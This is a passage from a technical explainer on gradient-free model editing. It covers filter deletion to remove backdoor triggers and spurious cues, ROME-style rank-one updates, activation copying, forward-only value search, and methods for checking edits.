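| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
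| Improve the worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore misleading text added by computer | 300 of about 83,000 | 51% | 89% |
| Ignore misleading text in real photographs | The same 300 | 54% | 86% |

The trigger was a blue square that appeared in half the aeroplane pictures used to train the network, so adding it to other pictures caused errors. Waterbirds and CelebA are datasets in which a misleading cue works for most images but fails for some groups. The misleading text is a label such as "taxi" placed on a household object, which can make the image model CLIP answer "taxi".

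Most of these edits did little harm elsewhere. Deleting the trigger filters changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point, and forgetting the fence class left overall accuracy intact, but the CelebA edit reduced test accuracy by 5%.

The edits needed few examples: 10 pairs of images with and without the trigger, 15 pairs for the misleading text, and 20 images from each group in Waterbirds and CelebA. They still needed many forward passes. COAR used 50,000 per image on this type of network, so the 20 images in the trigger pairs would take a million.

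Shah and colleagues also corrected individual mistakes. Deleting three filters changed one image's label from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" without changing the average output on other images. However, the edit did change the outputs for some of those images, most of all the ones that also showed pen-like objects.

Ghorbani and Zou used their Shapley values for a similar repair. Their network classified faces as male or female and was much less accurate on Black women than on other groups. They measured each filter's contribution to accuracy on PPB, a dataset with equal numbers of Black and white women and men, and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell slightly. Removing filters chosen by a gradient-based score raised the PPB average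 only to 88.7% and took 105 deletions, many more than with the Shapley values. They used PPB both to choose the filters and to measure the gain, so a test on another set of faces would be stronger evidence.

They also looked for filters that make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. This repair works only against attackers who don't know which filters were removed, because those who know can design new images for the edited network.

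### Why deletion is better at suppressing than installing

All these edits suppress something, even when they raise accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a score of 6 and the wrong class a score of 8, of which 5 points come from a filter that responds to misleading text. Deleting the filter lowers the wrong class's score to 3, so the classifier picks the right class. The network could already recognise the object, but the text had raised the wrong class's score above the right one's.

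Deleting components can't supply an answer that the model never learned. If its training data didn't include someone's new address, there is no reason to expect any combination of its existing components to produce it. Deleting an old answer also makes the model output whatever now scores highest, which may be another wrong answer. Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and that they used it partly to test whether large models can be edited without gradients.

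### The rank-one update

To install an answer, the researcher has to write new information into the weights. The rank-one update does this by changing one weight matrix, $W$, so that a chosen input $k$ (the key) produces a chosen output $v^*$ (the value). The smallest change that achieves this is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2}$$

Suppose one row of $W$ is (1, 1) and the key is (1, 2), so the output is 3, but it should be 8. The gap is 5 and the squared length of the key is also 5, so the update adds (1, 2) to the row. The new row, (2, 3), gives 8. An input at right angles to the key, such as (2, −1), still gives 1. But (1, 1), which resembles the key, now gives 5 instead of 2.

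In ROME, Meng and colleagues reduce this side effect with the matrix $C$, which records the activations that are common in ordinary text:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{v^* - Wk}{q^{\top}k}\,q^{\top}, \qquad q = C^{-1}k$$

The vector $q$ gives less weight to the parts of the key that are also common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia articles, and the same estimate can be used for every edit to that layer. They averaged the key over short random texts ending with the subject's name, which raised their overall editing score from 86.1 to 89.2. Both $C$ and $k$ can be computed with forward passes, and the formula then gives the weight change directly.

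The remaining quantity is $v^*$, which ROME finds by gradient descent in at most 20 steps. The search raises the probability of the new answer while keeping the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes a landmark, for example, as a landmark. Editing without gradients requires another way to get $v^*$.

The value in a rank-one edit can sometimes be set by hand. *SALVE* (2025) includes such an edit to the last layer of an image classifier, where each output is the score for one class. To suppress a class, the edit uses the original scores as the value, with that class's score changed to −10. Outputs of earlier layers don't have such a simple meaning.

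Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, instead computed the value from the model's weights, using the direction in the residual stream that raises the new token's score. On a language model the size of GPT-2 Small, this put the new token among the model's top ten predictions and raised the loss on other text by 0.068 nats, a 7% rise in perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error). With a value from gradient descent, the token reached first place, but the loss rose by 0.611 nats, or 84% in perplexity. The increases in loss aren't directly comparable because the two edits reached different ranks, and a token in the top ten is often not the model's answer. Oskin edited layer 10 of 12, which is proportionally much later in the network than the layer Meng and colleagues chose for GPT-2 XL (18 of 48).

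When Oskin left out $C$, the edit promoted the new token 70 times as much in contexts where it did not belong. The part of ROME that keeps an edit specific can therefore be computed without gradients. Oskin reduced the side effects further by writing an association into a single spare neuron, which put the new token in the top ten with a side effect of 0.0016 nats.

### Copying the value from another run

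If the model already produces the wanted activation on another input, the researcher can copy it. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) did this to help an image classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took a picture of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They used the network's activation for the snowy road just before the edited layer as the key, and its activation for the ordinary road just after that layer as the value. Editing with this one example reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not.

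Santurkar and colleagues also made a version of CLIP ignore the word "iPod" on household objects by mapping the text to a blank area, again from one example. This corrected all the errors in their test. COAR-Edit's deletions left some errors of this kind uncorrected, but they were tested on a different version of CLIP and with different images. Santurkar and colleagues used optimization to find the weight change because their layers were non-linear. The closed formula would be enough for the linear output matrix of a transformer's feed-forward block.

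Copying activations is harder for facts. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher could copy the activation for the Eiffel Tower, but this would probably carry over other facts about the Eiffel Tower. A cleaner source of activations is the same model run with the new information in its prompt. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, for a single token, extra context has the same effect on a transformer block as a rank-one weight change, which the researcher can compute from activations with and without the context.

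Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended this to many tokens. They ran each example with and without an instruction and recorded how the instruction shifted the attention output at every layer. If $a_i$ is the activation for token $i$ without the instruction and $\delta_i$ is the shift, the weight change that fits all the tokens best is

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

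The method needs two forward passes per example and a least-squares calculation for each layer. The table compares Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with the instruction in its prompt and with only the edited weights.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4% | 95.0% |
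| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Five to ten examples were enough for these edits. The method also installed invented dictionary entries, with 91% accuracy for 32 entries. But it changes every layer, so it does not use localization. Mazzawi and colleagues report no tests of how the edits affected unrelated prompts.

### Searching for the value with random changes

*MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ROME's rank-one update but finds the value vector with a search that uses only forward passes instead of gradient descent. For each of several random vectors, the method runs the model once with a small multiple of the vector added to the value and once with it subtracted, as when estimating attribution scores from small perturbations. It averages the resulting gradient estimates, takes a step and repeats, then inserts the final value with the rank-one formula.

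Lu and colleagues tested the method on three phones using Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. It scored 80.1 for edit success, 72.6 for leaving other facts alone, and 51.4 for using the new fact in related questions. Its edit success was 13.9 points below that of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two gradient-based methods. They attribute the gap to editing one layer instead of several, but also acknowledge that their method does worse than gradient-based ones on difficult facts.

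The search took about 20 times as many steps as gradient descent. Checking for success every 20 steps and stopping early cut the average time by more than 40%, and reusing the activations for the unchanged text that precedes the fact saved another 20 to 30%. With both changes, an edit took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 53 to 76 for ROME on the same phones. That comparison favours the forward-only method, because it ran on the phone's specialised AI chip while ROME ran on the ordinary processor. On a desktop-class GPU, ROME takes about two seconds to edit GPT-2 XL, a model half the size.

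The memory comparison, 6.2 GB against 46 GB for ROME, also favours the forward-only method. Lu and colleagues say the program they used for ROME was not optimised for training only part of a model. In Geyko and colleagues' iPhone experiments, backpropagation through a 3-billion-parameter model used less than 5 GB for prompts of up to 256 tokens, so a better program might fit a gradient-based edit on a phone.

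The search worked with nearly all of the model in 8- or 16-bit integers, which is the more useful result for models without usable gradients. Only the edited value and the layer before it used floating-point numbers. The original Qwen model is differentiable, but the version on the phones contained many of the rounding steps that make gradients unreliable.

In a fully integer model such as EGG, the last step could fail because the rank-one formula spreads small fractional changes over a whole matrix, and a change of 0.3 to an integer weight rounds to zero. The researcher would have to round the new weights before testing the model. Deletion avoids this because zero is an integer.

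### Why a small target helps

Localization has a practical use here that doesn't depend on finding the best place to edit. The noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of values being searched. For $d$ values, $N$ random vectors and a true gradient $g$,

$$\text{average squared error of the estimate} \approx \frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The error is as large as the gradient when $N$ is $d+1$. The table shows how many passes this takes for GPT-2 Small, at two per random vector.

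| What the researcher searches | Values | Passes for one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of one feed-forward block | 768 | 1,538 |
| That block's output matrix | 2.4 million | 4.7 million |
| The whole model | 124 million | 248 million |

These figures overstate how many passes a real search needs, because errors partly cancel over many steps. Evolution strategies have also tuned models with billions of parameters, which suggests that only some directions in parameter space affect the loss much. Still, searching one vector should take far fewer passes than searching a matrix.

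The saving comes from the size of the target, so a randomly chosen layer would provide it too. Location matters because it affects how directly an added vector changes the output. Oskin added vectors to the residual stream at different depths and measured how closely the resulting change at the output matched each vector's direction. The similarity was 0.11 for vectors added before the third layer (counting from one) and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before the last. A search at an early layer may therefore need to find a vector that works indirectly, through its effect on later layers.

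If editing a few heads or neurons is enough, the search can be even smaller. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into lasting changes to the output weights of individual heads and neurons. If average activations supply the directions, the researcher only has to find one strength per component. With five components, the formula gives 12 passes per estimate instead of 1,538.

### Checking the edit

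Before searching, the researcher should divide the prompts into three sets: one for locating components, one for choosing settings such as the layer and the number of deletions, and one for the final test. The test set should contain cases unlike those used for the edit. For example, Santurkar and colleagues edited with a police van and tested on other vehicles. Using the test set to choose between edits would make the test results too optimistic.

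The final test should include paraphrases, because an edit can depend on the exact wording. With 32 dictionary entries, Mazzawi and colleagues' edits were right 91% of the time on the question templates used for the edit, but only 42.7% of the time on new ones. With four entries, accuracy was 100% on the original templates and 83.3% on the new ones.

The check also needs questions to which the new answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editing methods on two language models. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English, the models answered "English" both to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets, and all did much worse when the model had to judge the new fact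 true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits only link the name to the new answer. Language models can also mishandle negation in facts they learned normally, so the researcher should run the same negated prompts on unedited facts for comparison.

Longer answers can reveal other problems that a question about the edited fact alone would miss. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, then asked what was around the island. After a ROME edit, the output mentioned Loch Lomond, which suggests the model could use the new fact. After a fine-tuning edit, the output described the island as a university campus.

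The next check is whether the edit caused damage elsewhere. Closely related cases are the most sensitive test, and CounterFact has ten such prompts for each edit. Santurkar and colleagues checked their snow edit on 246 other images containing snow, and accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications. The researcher should also run unrelated tasks and measure the loss on ordinary text, which can reveal broad damage that a short list of questions misses.

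These tests don't show that the location mattered. To test that, the researcher has to repeat the edit on random components of the same type, in the same layers where possible, with the same number of components and the same search effort. Equal effort matters because a flexible search can find a working edit in many places. Repeating the edit in random layers separately tests whether the choice of layer helped. If location made no difference, the located set would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing better than all 19 of 19 random sets. If the random sets do just as well, the edit may still be useful, but its success isn't evidence that the behaviour depends on the located components. On a phone, 19 control edits with the perturbation search would take 6 to 11 hours, so they are better run on faster hardware.
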